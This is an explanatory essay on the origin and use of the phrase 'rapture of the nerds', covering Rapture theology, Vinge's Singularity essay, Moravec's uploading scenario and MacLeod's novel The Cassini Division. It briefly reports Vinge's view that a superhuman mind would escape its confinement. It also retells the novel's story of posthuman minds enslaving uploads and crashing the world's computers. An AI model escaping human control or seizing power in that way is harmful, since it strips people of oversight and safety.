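# "Rapture of the nerds": where the phrase came from, how it spread, and what it did to debates about AI

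## What does the phrase mean, and what does it mock?

"Rapture of the nerds" is a mocking name for the hope that machines smarter than people will arrive within a lifetime, and that those who are ready will leave their bodies and death behind. People usually use it to mock belief in the Singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The phrase compares this forecast to the Rapture, a belief of some Protestants, mostly American, that Christ will lift true believers off the earth before the world's final disasters. Programmers and science-fiction readers take the place of the faithful. Writers commonly credit the phrase to Ken MacLeod's 1998 science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division*.

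### The Rapture

Belief in the rapture rests mainly on one passage in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In it, Christ descends to the sound of a trumpet, the Christian dead rise, and living believers "will be caught up" with them in the clouds. In *What is the rapture*, the historian of religion Philip Almond (2025) describes the sequence of events that believers expect, based around this text. The rapture can come at any moment, and those left behind will not know where the others have gone. Seven years of Tribulation follow, with wars, famines and persecution under the Antichrist, a world ruler who pretends to be Christ. Then Christ returns with the people he took, wins the battle of Armageddon and reigns from Jerusalem for a thousand years. After a last, short rebellion, God judges everyone and sends them to heaven or hell.

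Christians had always expected Christ to return, but the idea that he would come twice, first to fetch his followers and later to rule, took hold only in the 1830s, with John Nelson Darby, a former priest of the Church of Ireland. His system is called dispensationalism because it divides history into eras, or dispensations. According to the historian Timothy Weber in Christianity Today's *Dispensational Premillennialism* (1999), Darby thought that God had one plan for Israel and another for the church and would not pursue both at once, so the church had to leave before the prophecies about Israel could be fulfilled. Earlier believers in a thousand-year reign had put the Rapture at the end of the Tribulation and so expected to live through it, while Darby's followers expected to avoid it. Many conservative Protestants disliked the idea, and the Princeton theologian A. A. Hodge called it "an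 unscriptural and unprofitable theory".

Even so, an annotated Bible that C. I. Scofield published in 1909 spread the idea of the rapture across the United States. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) sold over 28 million copies by Almond's figures, and the *Left Behind* novels of Tim LaHaye and Jerry B. Jenkins, which began to appear in 1995, sold over 65 million. So by the late 1990s many readers, religious or not, were probably familiar with the idea.

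### The Singularity and uploading

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the other story its best-known form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He listed four possible sources: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that might "wake up" together with its users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. A critic had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so he specified that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

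Vinge argued that people can solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. Better minds would be faster still, and they could work on building even better minds, creating a feedback loop in which each round takes less time than the last. Vinge took this last step from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had called it an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge thought nobody could describe the result, and that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

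Vinge was frightened as well as hopeful. He did not think governments could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation gives an edge to whoever makes it. He also doubted that people could safely confine a superhuman mind, since one that thought a million times faster than its captors would find a way out. He wrote that things could get "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. Yet he also imagined a world of "benevolent gods", and remarked that one of his wishes might be to become one of them. A second version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), includes his best case, in which humans become their own successors and immortality is achievable. Even this troubled him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a tape loop, and a mind that did grow might feel little kinship with the person it started as.

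The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described how a person's mind might be copied into a computer to run as software, a procedure now known as uploading. In the version in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), which he adapted from his book *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient can press a button to replace the tissue's signals with the program's, and does so until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then makes the swap permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves down to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes up in a machine. The new mind can run a thousand times faster and keep spare copies of itself in case of accidents.

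Moravec meant this seriously. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he allowed readers to treat it as a thought experiment, but he called it a real and "highly desirable" possibility and described it as his answer to the prospect that machines would overtake people. In *After Life* he wrote that long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk.

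Moravec also did some of the arithmetic behind the dates. He estimated that matching the retina takes about a billion computer instructions a second, and that the whole brain does perhaps 10,000 times as much work. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so a supercomputer should match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The estimate is rough and covers only hardware. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's range of ten to forty years for the hardware.

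Two groups of transhumanists adopted these ideas. Transhumanists think people should use technology to exceed the limits of the human body and mind. The extropians, mostly libertarians, gathered around the philosopher Max More in California in the late 1980s and argued on an email list through the 1990s. Singularitarians expect the Singularity and think people should work to bring it about or to make it go well. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the most famous Singularitarian. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, calls the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect", though he is hardly neutral, since he co-founded a rival, left-leaning transhumanist institute.

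### How well the two stories match

Sympathisers noticed early that the Singularity resembled the Rapture. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had just published a book about the Singularity, admitted in Brin, Broderick and others' *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) that people had heard such prophecies before, in "revelations of End Time and Rapture". He regretted that the dates fell so close together.

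Believers expect both the Rapture and the Singularity soon. Lindsey reasoned that the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948 would also see the end, which gave him a deadline of about 40 years. Vinge's window for the Singularity closes in 2030, and Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, gave about 2035 as the most common guess. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, found that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect a transformation within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. The jibe fits strict doctrine less well than it fits people who set dates, such as Lindsey. Durbin (2022), in *Dispensationalism*, cites the anthropologist Susan Harding on that doctrine, which holds that nobody can know the date of the Rapture.

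The Rapture and the Singularity are both supposed to happen suddenly, and they are described in similar words. Paul told the Corinthians that believers would change "in the twinkling of an eye", and Vinge expected the old rules to disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

Both stories also offer a new body. Lindsey promised readers who disliked their own "a glorious new body" that would not age or hurt. Moravec's patient wakes in "a shiny new body of the style, color, and material of your choice". The living escape death in both stories, and perhaps some of the dead do too. Many extropians had arranged for cryonic suspension, in which technicians freeze a body in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive it.

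The joke is rudest about the remaining two points, an elect group and a crowd left behind. Hughes writes that most singularitarians expect to be among the lucky few, along with other "well-wired technorati", but he offers no survey to support "most". His strongest evidence is Moravec, who wrote in a later book that more capable neighbours might routinely eat humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". Vinge was gentler and hoped the "stay-behinds" would be treated kindly. But his earlier novel, *Marooned in Realtime*, comes closer to the Rapture than anything in the essay. As Hibbert and colleagues summarise it, progress becomes very rapid and then mankind disappears, at least as far as people who were in suspended animation at the time can tell.

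Even so, the two stories differ on who is saved. A person qualifies for the Rapture by believing, whereas getting a new body from Moravec's surgeon would depend on access to the surgeon, not on belief in the Singularity.

### Where the match fails

The plainest difference is that human technology starts the Singularity in Kurzweil's account, whereas in Lindsey's God does the rescuing and people have almost no part in it. Cole-Turner warns against overstating this, because once superhuman intelligence exists, the human role shrinks in Kurzweil's account too and something godlike takes over. That is fair, but this godlike thing arrives only at the end, as a product, with no prior plan or promises.

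Moravec's future also involves no judgement of sins, and the humans who lose out do so because they are slow. Hughes reads "damnation for the late adopters" into the passage, which stretches the word "damnation". He also quotes the 2012 Wikipedia article on singularitarianism, whose list of differences, presumably written by a believer, includes "no revenge against non-believers".

A third difference is that people can study the supposed cause of the Singularity and find that it is not operating. Vinge described what failure would look like: hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". Dispensationalists also collected signs, including labour unrest, the sinking of the *Titanic* and radio on Weber's list in Christianity Today, but these could only count in favour of their belief. If the Rapture may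 come at any moment and its date is unknowable, another year without it is not evidence against it. Singularitarians can also keep moving the date, but then they avoid a test that follows from their own theory.

The Rapture cannot go wrong for the people it takes, and the horrors fall on those who remain. The Singularity, however, may end badly for everyone. In Vinge's bad case, its builders die along with everybody else. The picture of a nerd waiting happily to be saved does not describe someone who expects that outcome.

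### Three things a speaker may mean

People who use the phrase may be making any of three charges, and an answer to one of them can miss the others entirely.

People who use the phrase sometimes mean that the Singularity will not happen. Weird Things' *the nerd rapture* (2019), a podcast episode, rated the Singularity "about as realistic as getting an admission letter to Hogwarts", with eleven years still left in Vinge's predicted window. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same criticism in 2008, in a remark that The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) quotes. He argued that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and that the domed cities and jet-packs imagined in his childhood never came. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with religion, and evidence about machines would settle it.

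The second charge is that people believe in the Singularity for bad reasons, either because they fear death or because they want a heaven and have found one that suits an atheist. When transhumanists laughed at the preacher Harold Camping's announcement that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011, First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) replied that they were open to the same ridicule. The novelist Cory Doctorow was milder in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, saying he was unsure whether the Singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". This charge could be true of a particular believer even if the Singularity arrived on schedule, and whether it should lower anyone's confidence in the forecast is a separate question. Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, answered that the Singularity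 calls for confidence in human skill, not faith in supernatural powers. That addresses the second charge but not the first, since confidence in human skill can also be misplaced.

The third is that it would serve only people like you. The headline of Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is "The Singularity" The Elite Geeks' Version Of "The Rapture"?* implies this. Someone can make this complaint without doubting the technology, and the complaint is stronger if the technology works. One contributor to the 1998 *comments on Vinge's Singularity* assumed that "most of humanity won't take part" and expected those left out to be outraged. Vinge worried that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The singularitarian list that Hughes quotes includes the claim of "no insider privilege", but that is a hope about how people would share the technology. Nothing in Moravec's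 operating theatre scenario guarantees equal access, and the first patients would presumably be those who could pay.

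## What does The Cassini Division do with the phrase?

Ken MacLeod's novel uses the wording "the Rapture for nerds", where most people now say "of the nerds". Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis on the Singularity in science fiction, finds the phrase on page 115 of the novel, where a character whom Stephens does not name "sneeringly" dismisses the Singularity. Jef Poskanzer, a reader in Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), remembered the narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, "mocking the Outwarders", a faction who had turned themselves into superhuman software. Poskanzer was relying on memory and said that MacLeod had used the phrase only "approximately". Ellen is probably the speaker, since she tells the story and despises the Outwarders.

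In *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* (Los Angeles Review of Books), Pawel Frelik calls the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic" and credits MacLeod with its first use, which MacLeod reportedly denies. Frelik does not mention that the Singularity happened two centuries before the novel begins. While people elsewhere use the phrase to scoff at a forecast, MacLeod's character is scoffing at people who really did leave their bodies, became something like gods and took a moon apart.

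MacLeod's target was more likely the extropians than Ray Kurzweil, and several extropians recognised themselves in *The Cassini Division*. Stephens thinks MacLeod had Kurzweil in mind, but the dates make this doubtful. Ericson (1998) reviewed the British edition of the novel in the summer of 1998, and *The Singularity Is Near*, the Kurzweil book that Stephens mostly discusses, came out in 2005.

### A socialist writing about libertarians

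MacLeod is Scottish and was a Trotskyist activist, part of the revolutionary left that opposed Stalin. He graduated from Glasgow University in 1976 and went on to work in computing, according to the biography in Hachette's *The Cassini Division*. In *The free development of each is the condition of the war*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2015) suspects that MacLeod drew on the Trotskyist tradition for the novel's politics. Shalizi adds that MacLeod is no longer a communist or even a Marxist, and quotes his view that communism served "to clear the ground for capitalism". In an earlier page, The Bactra Review's *The Cassini Division*, Shalizi placed MacLeod's serious ideas near those of Alec Nove, an economist who argued for a socialism that kept some markets.

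In *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, a post to the extropians' list, Damien Sullivan (2000) reported that MacLeod "doesn't actually believe in AI at all". Sullivan recalled him saying that libertarians tended to favour the idea, while socialists, though materialists about everything else, seemed to avoid it. This account is second-hand, and Sullivan could not explain MacLeod's reasons. If it is right, MacLeod built his plot on something he thought would not happen, so the plot was not his forecast.

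*The Cassini Division* is the third of MacLeod's four Fall Revolution novels, after *The Star Fraction* (1995) and *The Stone Canal* (1996) and before *The Sky Road* (1999). Damien Broderick, who had himself compared the Singularity to the Rapture in 1998, described the series in another post of the same title (Broderick, 2000). *The Stone Canal* and *The Cassini Division* set the Solar Union, an anarchist and socialist utopia centred on a damaged Earth, against New Mars, an anarchist and capitalist utopian colony 10,000 light years away at the far end of a wormhole. The nerds ascend in this future, but *The Sky Road* changes the history so that the Singularity never happens or at least comes later.

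Libertarians liked the books. Ericson, writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, noted that *The Star Fraction* had won the society's Prometheus Award, and an editor's note added that *The Stone Canal* had just won it too. He called *The Cassini Division* "explicitly libertarian" and enjoyed the golden statue of Ludwig von Mises, an opponent of socialist planning, in the hall of the Union's Central Planning Board. MacLeod knew the people he was making fun of and had read some of the same books. In his thank-you note for the award, he had said he was inspired by authors such as Robert Heinlein and by the "imagined stateless socialisms" of Ursula Le Guin and Iain Banks.

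### The nerds ascend

The novel opens in 2303, and Ellen recounts the history of the Outwarders in the first chapter. They began as people "arguing politics with us in the sweaty confines of primitive space habitats". Within a few years they were superhuman. They broke up Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, into a ring of debris and machinery, and opened a wormhole 1,600 metres wide. Two hundred years later, Ellen's side still cannot explain how they did it.

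The economist Robin Hanson (2000) started the discussion on the extropians' list with his post *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, which gave the fullest account of how the split came about. While Earth was in trouble, the people living in space divided into two camps. The "beautiful people" had a lot of sex and wanted to help Earth, and the Outwarders were nerds who wanted to conquer the universe for their own glory. The Outwarders seized resources, killed many of the others and uploaded more of them to serve as slaves. At Jupiter they made millions of uploaded copies to do the dirty work and grew into creatures as large as a million minds.

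Then something went wrong with the fast minds. Ellen does not know whether they reached some limit in processing speed, attained enlightenment "or perhaps simply wandered". Broderick describes them as "trapped in psychotic virtual realities". Vinge had worried that an immortal mind might end up like a tape loop, and something similar seems to have happened to the Outwarders in a very short time. Most of them disintegrated. The rest drifted down into Jupiter's atmosphere, recovered some grip on reality, and a few years later broadcast viruses that crashed every computer in the solar system. On Earth, already suffering from political collapse and plague, the crash helped cause a dark century. The survivors gave up electronic computing almost entirely and built mechanical computers, which the viruses could not infect.

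Whether or not MacLeod planned it, this follows Darby's version of the end times fairly closely. A small group leaves its bodies and goes up into the sky, and those left behind endure years of disaster. The story differs from Darby's in that the people who left cause the disaster themselves, by radio, and took some others against their will. Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Cassini Division* opens with the question of what happens when the Singularity leaves you behind, or worse, uploads a copy of you by force and puts your mind to work building a wormhole.

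The Cassini Division of the title is the armed force that has kept the posthumans inside Jupiter ever since by destroying whatever rises out of the atmosphere. Its purpose, in Ellen's words, is "to kick post-human ass". Allbery (2023), in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, could think of no other science-fiction novel in which unmodified humans fight a sudden Singularity to a standstill. In Allbery's view, most writers either let the Singularity sweep nearly everyone away or have someone stop it before it starts. MacLeod saw that posthumans might disagree among themselves and suffer collapses, which their enemies could exploit.

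### The creed of the person who sneers

Ellen and her comrades live by a philosophy they call the true knowledge. Korean and Japanese bonded labourers invented it in a camp whose library held only old books by writers such as Marx, Nietzsche, Darwin and Herbert Spencer. In a passage that both Shalizi and Allbery quote at length, Ellen explains that life survives by consuming matter and other life, and that there is no morality above this. "Might makes right, and power makes freedom," she says. According to the true knowledge, people should work together when their interests coincide and fight it out when their interests conflict. The Union's socialism is thus a very large alliance of selfish people who have worked out that together they are stronger than anyone who might want to rule them.

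This creed gives Ellen no reason to be merciful to Jupiter, and neither does her opinion of uploads, since she thinks software imitating a person has no inner life. At a party in the first chapter she meets Jonathan Wilde, a man who died in the twenty-first century and now exists as a copy. She regards him as "just a clever copy" of a human being. She is less sure about his companion Meg, an artificial personality whom she likes and whose charm she calls genuine. According to Kara.Reviews, members of the Division back up their minds before dangerous missions but load the backups only into cloned bodies. Even then, Ellen considers the result a copy of the original person and not a continuation.

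Ellen already has much of what the nerds wanted. She looks about twenty and is more than ten times that age. If she dies, a copy of her can wake up in a new body. She says the Union has replaced "piety with immortality".

Ellen also talks like a convert. She says the true knowledge struck her people "with the force of a revelation", a phrase Shalizi picks out. Goodreads' *The Cassini Division Quotes* includes her line "On this rock we had built our church", which adapts Christ's words to Peter. At the party, Wilde teases the Union for turning a dead man's sayings into scripture and the man into a martyred prophet, which he calls "almost the only irrationality you people have left". A few pages later, Ellen quotes chapter and verse from the Books of Jordan.

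MacLeod, a former Trotskyist, was surely making fun of both Marxism and the Singularity when he had a socialist jeer at other people's Rapture and gave her a church of her own. People have compared Marxism to a religion for as long as they have compared the Singularity to one, and probably longer. Stephens argues that in both, history moves by necessity towards a break, with utopia on the other side.

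Many readers have nonetheless taken Ellen for MacLeod's mouthpiece. Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod* disagrees because he mocks her and her colleagues at several points, including a key moment at the climax. Shalizi and Allbery both doubt that MacLeod believes the true knowledge. Allbery does not find it credible even in the story, because people want rules they can rely on, and constantly testing one's power against rival coalitions is "a sport, not a governing philosophy".

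### What Ellen finds out

Ellen's mission is to find a way through the wormhole. More fast minds are stored on New Mars, and the Division fears that the capitalists there will wake them. Wilde knows the route and refuses to tell her, so she goes looking for Isambard Kingdom Malley, the physicist whose mathematics underlies the wormhole. Meanwhile, the minds in Jupiter are recovering.

Hanson's post summarizes the rest of the plot. The humans are ready to destroy everything on Jupiter but decide to talk first. The Jovians they meet seem reasonable, and when asked, they stop the viruses and explain how to reach New Mars. At some point Ellen spends time as an upload and discovers that she still has an inner life, and that the Union has been wrong about uploads.

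The case for Ellen's side also weakens when she has to argue it. Shalizi quotes an exchange in which Mary-Lou Smith asks her why beings with more power and intelligence should be worse than humans. Ellen answers with her deepest principle, "Because good means good for us!" Smith asks who "us" is. She says that minds of any kind are machines in a mindless universe, and that they become "us" whenever they can work together. Shalizi thinks Ellen's argument is much the weaker one, because the true knowledge recommends an alliance with anyone strong whose interests fit one's own. He thinks her one way out is to destroy the Jovians, if she can, because then there would be no power left to join or fear.

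Many groups on New Mars want to trade with Jupiter, and they send ships through the wormhole despite warnings about the viruses. Something from Jupiter takes over the ships, and the humans treat this as grounds for killing every mind on the planet. Readers disagree about what that something was. Hanson says it was viruses. Sullivan remembered a Jovian seizing control, and compared it to one of the godlike "Powers" in Vinge's fiction. The difference matters a good deal to the morality of the ending. If a Jovian hijacked the ships, it committed an act of war, though other Jovians may have had no part in it. If leftover viruses were responsible, the humans may have wiped out a people for failing to remove them.

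Kara.Reviews complains that Ellen "turns out to be right about everything after all". Ellen is right, or at least the story gives her grounds to think so, that something on Jupiter is still dangerous, but she was wrong to believe that uploads aren't conscious. In a 1999 review, Shalizi could not decide whether she had saved humanity or was the biggest mass murderer in history. She could be a murderer only because the Jovians are conscious; otherwise she would have just switched off some hostile machinery.

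Page 115 is about halfway through the book, so the sneer probably comes before Ellen changes her mind. By the end, anyone in MacLeod's world who used the joke to mean that uploading cannot work would be mistaken, because the nerds did upload themselves and were conscious inside the machines. The complaint that uploading would serve only people like them holds up much better, since they enslaved or killed the neighbours who stood in their way. As for wishful thinking, they got the power and the new form of life they had hoped for, but then most of them fell apart. These events are not evidence about real uploading, and MacLeod may well have agreed with the sneer there.

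### The extropians recognise themselves

People on the extropians' list took the book surprisingly well. In *Re: Read any good books lately?*, posted on 13 August 1999, Anthony Garcia (1999) guessed, partly as a compliment, that MacLeod must have been "lurking" on the list (reading without posting) for years, because he handled extropian ethics with such familiarity. Garcia noticed that the narrator was "vehemently anti-transhuman" and suspected that MacLeod shared some of her attitudes, but he strongly recommended the novel as a way to see how people might express opposition to transhumanism. His main complaint was that MacLeod never explains how the socialist economy works ("Gee, I wonder why?").

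Hanson went further in October 2000 and tried to learn from the attack. "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book", he wrote. As he read it, MacLeod grants the extropians nearly all their technical and economic claims. Uploading and wormholes work, and so does a stateless society where everything is for sale, though it is culturally backward. In his reading, the extropians' crime is selfishness, which leaves them self-absorbed in virtual reality and makes them so grabby when they have power that everyone else unites to kill them. They reminded Hanson of the Ferengi, the greedy and ugly traders in *Star Trek*, who are useful to have around but whom nobody wants as friends, lovers or rulers.

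He conceded that people on the list did, on average, strike outsiders as less sexy, less cultured and more selfish than others, and more interested in distant things than in the people around them. He thought this helped to explain why the public disliked cryonics and was not thrilled at the idea of extropians becoming superhuman. Neither Hanson nor Garcia mentioned the line about the Rapture. The book's suggestion that extropians were selfish stung Hanson, at least, but he seems not to have cared whether anyone thought them religious.

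Broderick objected within hours that nobody could infer MacLeod's opinion from one novel in a series of four. American readers were particularly at risk of doing so, because *The Cassini Division* was MacLeod's third novel but the first to come out in the United States (Publishers Weekly, *The Cassini Division*), so many of them met the posthumans only from Ellen's point of view. Hanson (2000) replied the next morning that he was not trying to work out what MacLeod thought. He wanted to treat the book as a critique of "us" and take it to heart, because it expressed a common feeling. He also pointed out that MacLeod doesn't object to machines that look and think like people, but is horrified by uploads that leave behind the human form, speed and style of thought.

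In a reply the same day, Broderick (2000) still thought Hanson had drawn the wrong lesson. The monsters on Jupiter are "explicitly a kind of botched first pass", he wrote, and MacLeod shows kinder AIs elsewhere. He seemed to recall that one of them narrates *The Stone Canal*, and humans eventually accept them.

Sullivan joined in at the end of the month and called Hanson's talk of "evil" fastminds simplistic. He read the book as describing a war between predators. The posthumans started it while they were still human, when, "like many on this list", they bragged about humanity's coming extinction and planned to take apart the planets, including Earth. He thought Ellen would distrust even peaceful Jovians, because they are more capable than humans and nobody could tell whether they were honest or just waiting to turn on people. Sullivan also supplied the best evidence for Broderick's side.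 He said that in the wider series, a fastmind friendly to humans created the Solar Union, and the first fastminds in history were "innocent and angelic" until someone wiped them out.

He then came to agree that "Robin's basically right", because the Jovians are a threat only as a result of having grown out of selfish and aggressive people, whom he named in parentheses: "(Extropians.)" This is the most persuasive of the three readings. The artificial minds in MacLeod's series are good or bad depending on who they were or who made them. That fits Broderick's examples, and it makes the charge against the extropians more pointed than a general fear of machines would.

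### Hanson's answer to the charge

Hanson argued in defence that the extropians' selfishness would not matter. He thought small groups had almost never changed history by controlling some technology, as they often do in science fiction, and were unlikely to start. Most change, he argued, comes from "large broad social forces", and any organisation big enough to have real power over others is a coalition of many types of people with many kinds of values. He called the idea that a few nerds might take over the world with AI or nanotechnology developed in an obscure lab "just fantasy". He thought techie nerds would remain "largely powerless" even if everything they predicted came true, and that the most they could do was make others pay attention to the possibilities.

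Twenty-six years later, a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, with several Chinese firms some way behind. Hanson was right about the obscure lab. These companies are famous and very expensive to run, they depend on investors, chip makers, power suppliers and paying customers, and governments can regulate them. Competition also pushes them towards similar decisions whatever their founders believe, which is the sort of broad force he had in mind.

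"Largely powerless" no longer fits, though. A fairly small number of technical people now decide what the leading models will refuse to do and when a new one is safe enough to release, and those decisions affect hundreds of millions of people. The values of these decision-makers can make a difference wherever the market leaves them a choice. This does not prove MacLeod's charge, because people can have power without using it selfishly, but Hanson can no longer answer the charge by saying that their values are irrelevant.

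The argument also has a gap, which the novel illustrates. Leaders have to share power with a coalition because they need the work of people who can refuse. The Outwarders avoid this by making millions of copies of minds and setting them to work. Hanson's evidence comes from a past in which nobody could do that. AI companies still need a great many people, but they are trying to automate their own research, and the more they succeed, the fewer people's cooperation they will need.

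## Did Ken MacLeod coin it?

MacLeod probably didn't coin the phrase, although no earlier example is known. His novel contains the oldest use with a firm date, and many later writers name him as the source. But Charles Stross, a science-fiction novelist and friend of MacLeod's, remembers him saying that he got the phrase elsewhere, and MacLeod has reportedly disowned it in print.

The question is hard to answer partly because "coin" can mean being the first to compare the Singularity to the Rapture, being the first to say the phrase, being the first to print it, or making it well known. Four different people may have done these things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

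### Who printed it first?

*The Cassini Division* was out in Britain by the summer of 1998, so the phrase existed by then, but it may be older. Lexicographers likewise treat a printed quotation as evidence that a word was in use by that date, not that the writer coined it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gathers dated examples of the genre's vocabulary, and SF Dictionary's *Ken MacLeod* lists 14 quotations from his work. They include "anti-gravity" from a 2004 novel and "cold-sleep" from a 2000 novel. Science-fiction writers had been using both words for decades, so MacLeod did not coin either.

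MacLeod probably wrote the line about the Rapture in 1997 or early 1998. In *Response*, a reply to several essays about his work, he recalled that in 1997 he had finished two novels and was wondering "with a certain urgency" where the story went next (MacLeod, 2015). If he borrowed the phrase, he must have read or heard it before he finished the third novel.

There is no known use of "rapture of the nerds", "rapture for nerds", "rapture of the geeks" or "nerd rapture" from before *The Cassini Division*. This is some evidence that MacLeod coined the phrase, but not much, because the likeliest places for such a joke are the hardest to search. People make jokes in bars and at conventions, where nobody keeps an archive, and even a search of an archive can fail. When Hanson wrote about the novel on the extropians' list in October 2000, he thought he remembered some discussion of it there but couldn't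 find any mention in the list's archives. Garcia's post recommending the novel, from August 1999, still survives. A search could just as easily miss a passing joke from the early 1990s.

MacLeod was therefore probably the first person to use the phrase in a published book, with a likelihood of perhaps 80%. The chance that someone had already used it in a newsgroup, an email or a small magazine is closer to 50%.

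### What MacLeod is supposed to have said

Stross's evidence comes from the online discussion with Cory Doctorow and colleagues in September 2012, just after Stross and Doctorow published the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. A reader named Rick Brown was sure he had seen the title before, as a throwaway line in a book. Jef Poskanzer suggested *The Cassini Division*. The next day Brown found a New York Times article which said that MacLeod had "described the idea of the singularity as the Rapture of the nerds", and he considered the matter settled. Five minutes later Stross corrected him, writing that he could not remember the original source but that "Ken says he acquired" the phrase "elsewhere". Stross promised to "ask him again" the next time they met, but warned that they usually met in a pub and that beer was bad for his short-term memory.

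The word "again" suggests that Stross had already asked once, and that MacLeod may have named the source and Stross forgotten it. If Stross did ask again, he did not report the answer in the discussion.

This testimony is second-hand and casual, and it came at least fourteen years after the event, but it deserves a fair amount of weight. Stross knew MacLeod well and was answering a question about where the phrase came from. Neither man had anything to gain by denying MacLeod the credit. When people misremember the origin of a good line, they usually think they came up with it themselves.

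Four years earlier, Stross had seemed to credit MacLeod with the phrase. According to an article that Canavan (2008) quoted in a blog post, Stross complained that writers had misused Vinge's idea as "magic pixie dust that could do anything", and said the Singularity had become a placeholder for what MacLeod "dubbed" the rapture of the nerds. Stross may have learned about the earlier source between 2008 and 2012, or he may have used "dubbed" loosely. Either way, his later statement is better evidence, because in 2008 he mentioned MacLeod only in passing.

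A widely read online biography of MacLeod also says that he denies coining the phrase, citing his essay for the magazine Aeon, "Communism failed. What about the ideal of global humanity?" The biography does not quote the denial, so it is unclear whether he was disowning these particular words, disowning the general joke, or saying that he was no longer sure. Its account agrees with Stross's, but the two are not independent, since both go back to MacLeod.

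MacLeod's other remarks about his sources make a denial easy to believe. In *Response* he describes "grabbing some bright piece of pop sci and running with it" as an old practice in science fiction, including his own. He traces Ellen's philosophy, the true knowledge, to a sentence about voting and force in Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* and to Dora Marsden, a feminist editor who wrote in 1914 that "the world falls to him who can take it". He says that Marsden "essentially invented" the true knowledge, and that he found her through an online journal run by Svein Olav Nyberg, a mathematician at the university where he worked. He doesn't mention the joke about the Rapture in that account, but a novelist who credits a half-forgotten editor with his book's central idea is unlikely to have claimed someone else's one-line joke.

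### How good are the credits?

Most writers who name MacLeod do not say that he invented the phrase. In a July 2007 column for Locus, a science-fiction trade magazine, Doctorow wrote that MacLeod "calls" the Singularity the rapture of the nerds. The New York Times had earlier used the verb "described". Either verb would fit if he had borrowed the phrase. Frelik credited him with the first use but offered no evidence beyond the novel.

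These credits are also not fully independent. Doctorow and Stross had been writing fiction together for years before Doctorow's column appeared, and Stross knew MacLeod personally. One conversation among friends could account for several of the citations, and journalists could then have repeated the attribution.

The difference in wording supports the same conclusion. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to a science-fiction newsgroup, kept the novel's "for nerds". Doctorow, the Times and Stross all have "of the nerds", so they were probably not copying from the book. One possible explanation is that "of the nerds" was already in circulation and MacLeod altered it. That would fit Stross's story, since he says MacLeod acquired the phrase as "the Rapture of the nerds". Ordinary misquotation explains the change just as well, because "of the nerds" is easier to say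 and anyone who remembered the 1984 film *Revenge of the Nerds* could easily have slipped into it.

It is about 75% likely that someone else used the phrase, or something very close to it, before MacLeod did, because the evidence crediting him is weak and his denial that he coined it is plausible. The estimate is not higher mainly because nobody has named an earlier user.

### The extropians' own joke

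If MacLeod picked the phrase up elsewhere, the extropians' email list is an obvious place to look. Stross told Doctorow and colleagues that he had joined the list, or an early successor to it, in early 1991, and that it was "where I first ran into Ken MacLeod". This supports Garcia's guess that MacLeod had been reading the list for years, but Stross doesn't date the meeting or connect the phrase with the list.

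MacLeod certainly read some of the same books as the extropians. Their FAQ, as reproduced by Hibbert and colleagues, lists ten books that cover the basics of extropian thought. MacLeod's listed sources for his first two novels include two of them, Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for replacing the state with markets.

The extropians also had a Rapture joke at their own expense. In June 1999, Williams (1999) reviewed three books about the future for the business magazine Red Herring, in *On our way to the technorapture*. He began with Americans whose bumper stickers warn that their cars will be driverless when the Rapture comes, then turned to people who expected technology to make life very strange by the 2030s. "Extropians jokingly refer to this as 'the technorapture'", he wrote. Williams found it impossible to take the extropians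 as seriously as they took themselves.

The same joke appears in a comic dictionary called *Godling's Glossary*, which defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture" and goes on to call it a black hole in the extropian worldview, with gravity so strong "that no light can be shed on what lies beyond it". *The Singularity*, a page on the Transhuman Page website run by the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, opens with this definition. Sandberg gives the author as "David Victor de Transend", plainly a pseudonym.

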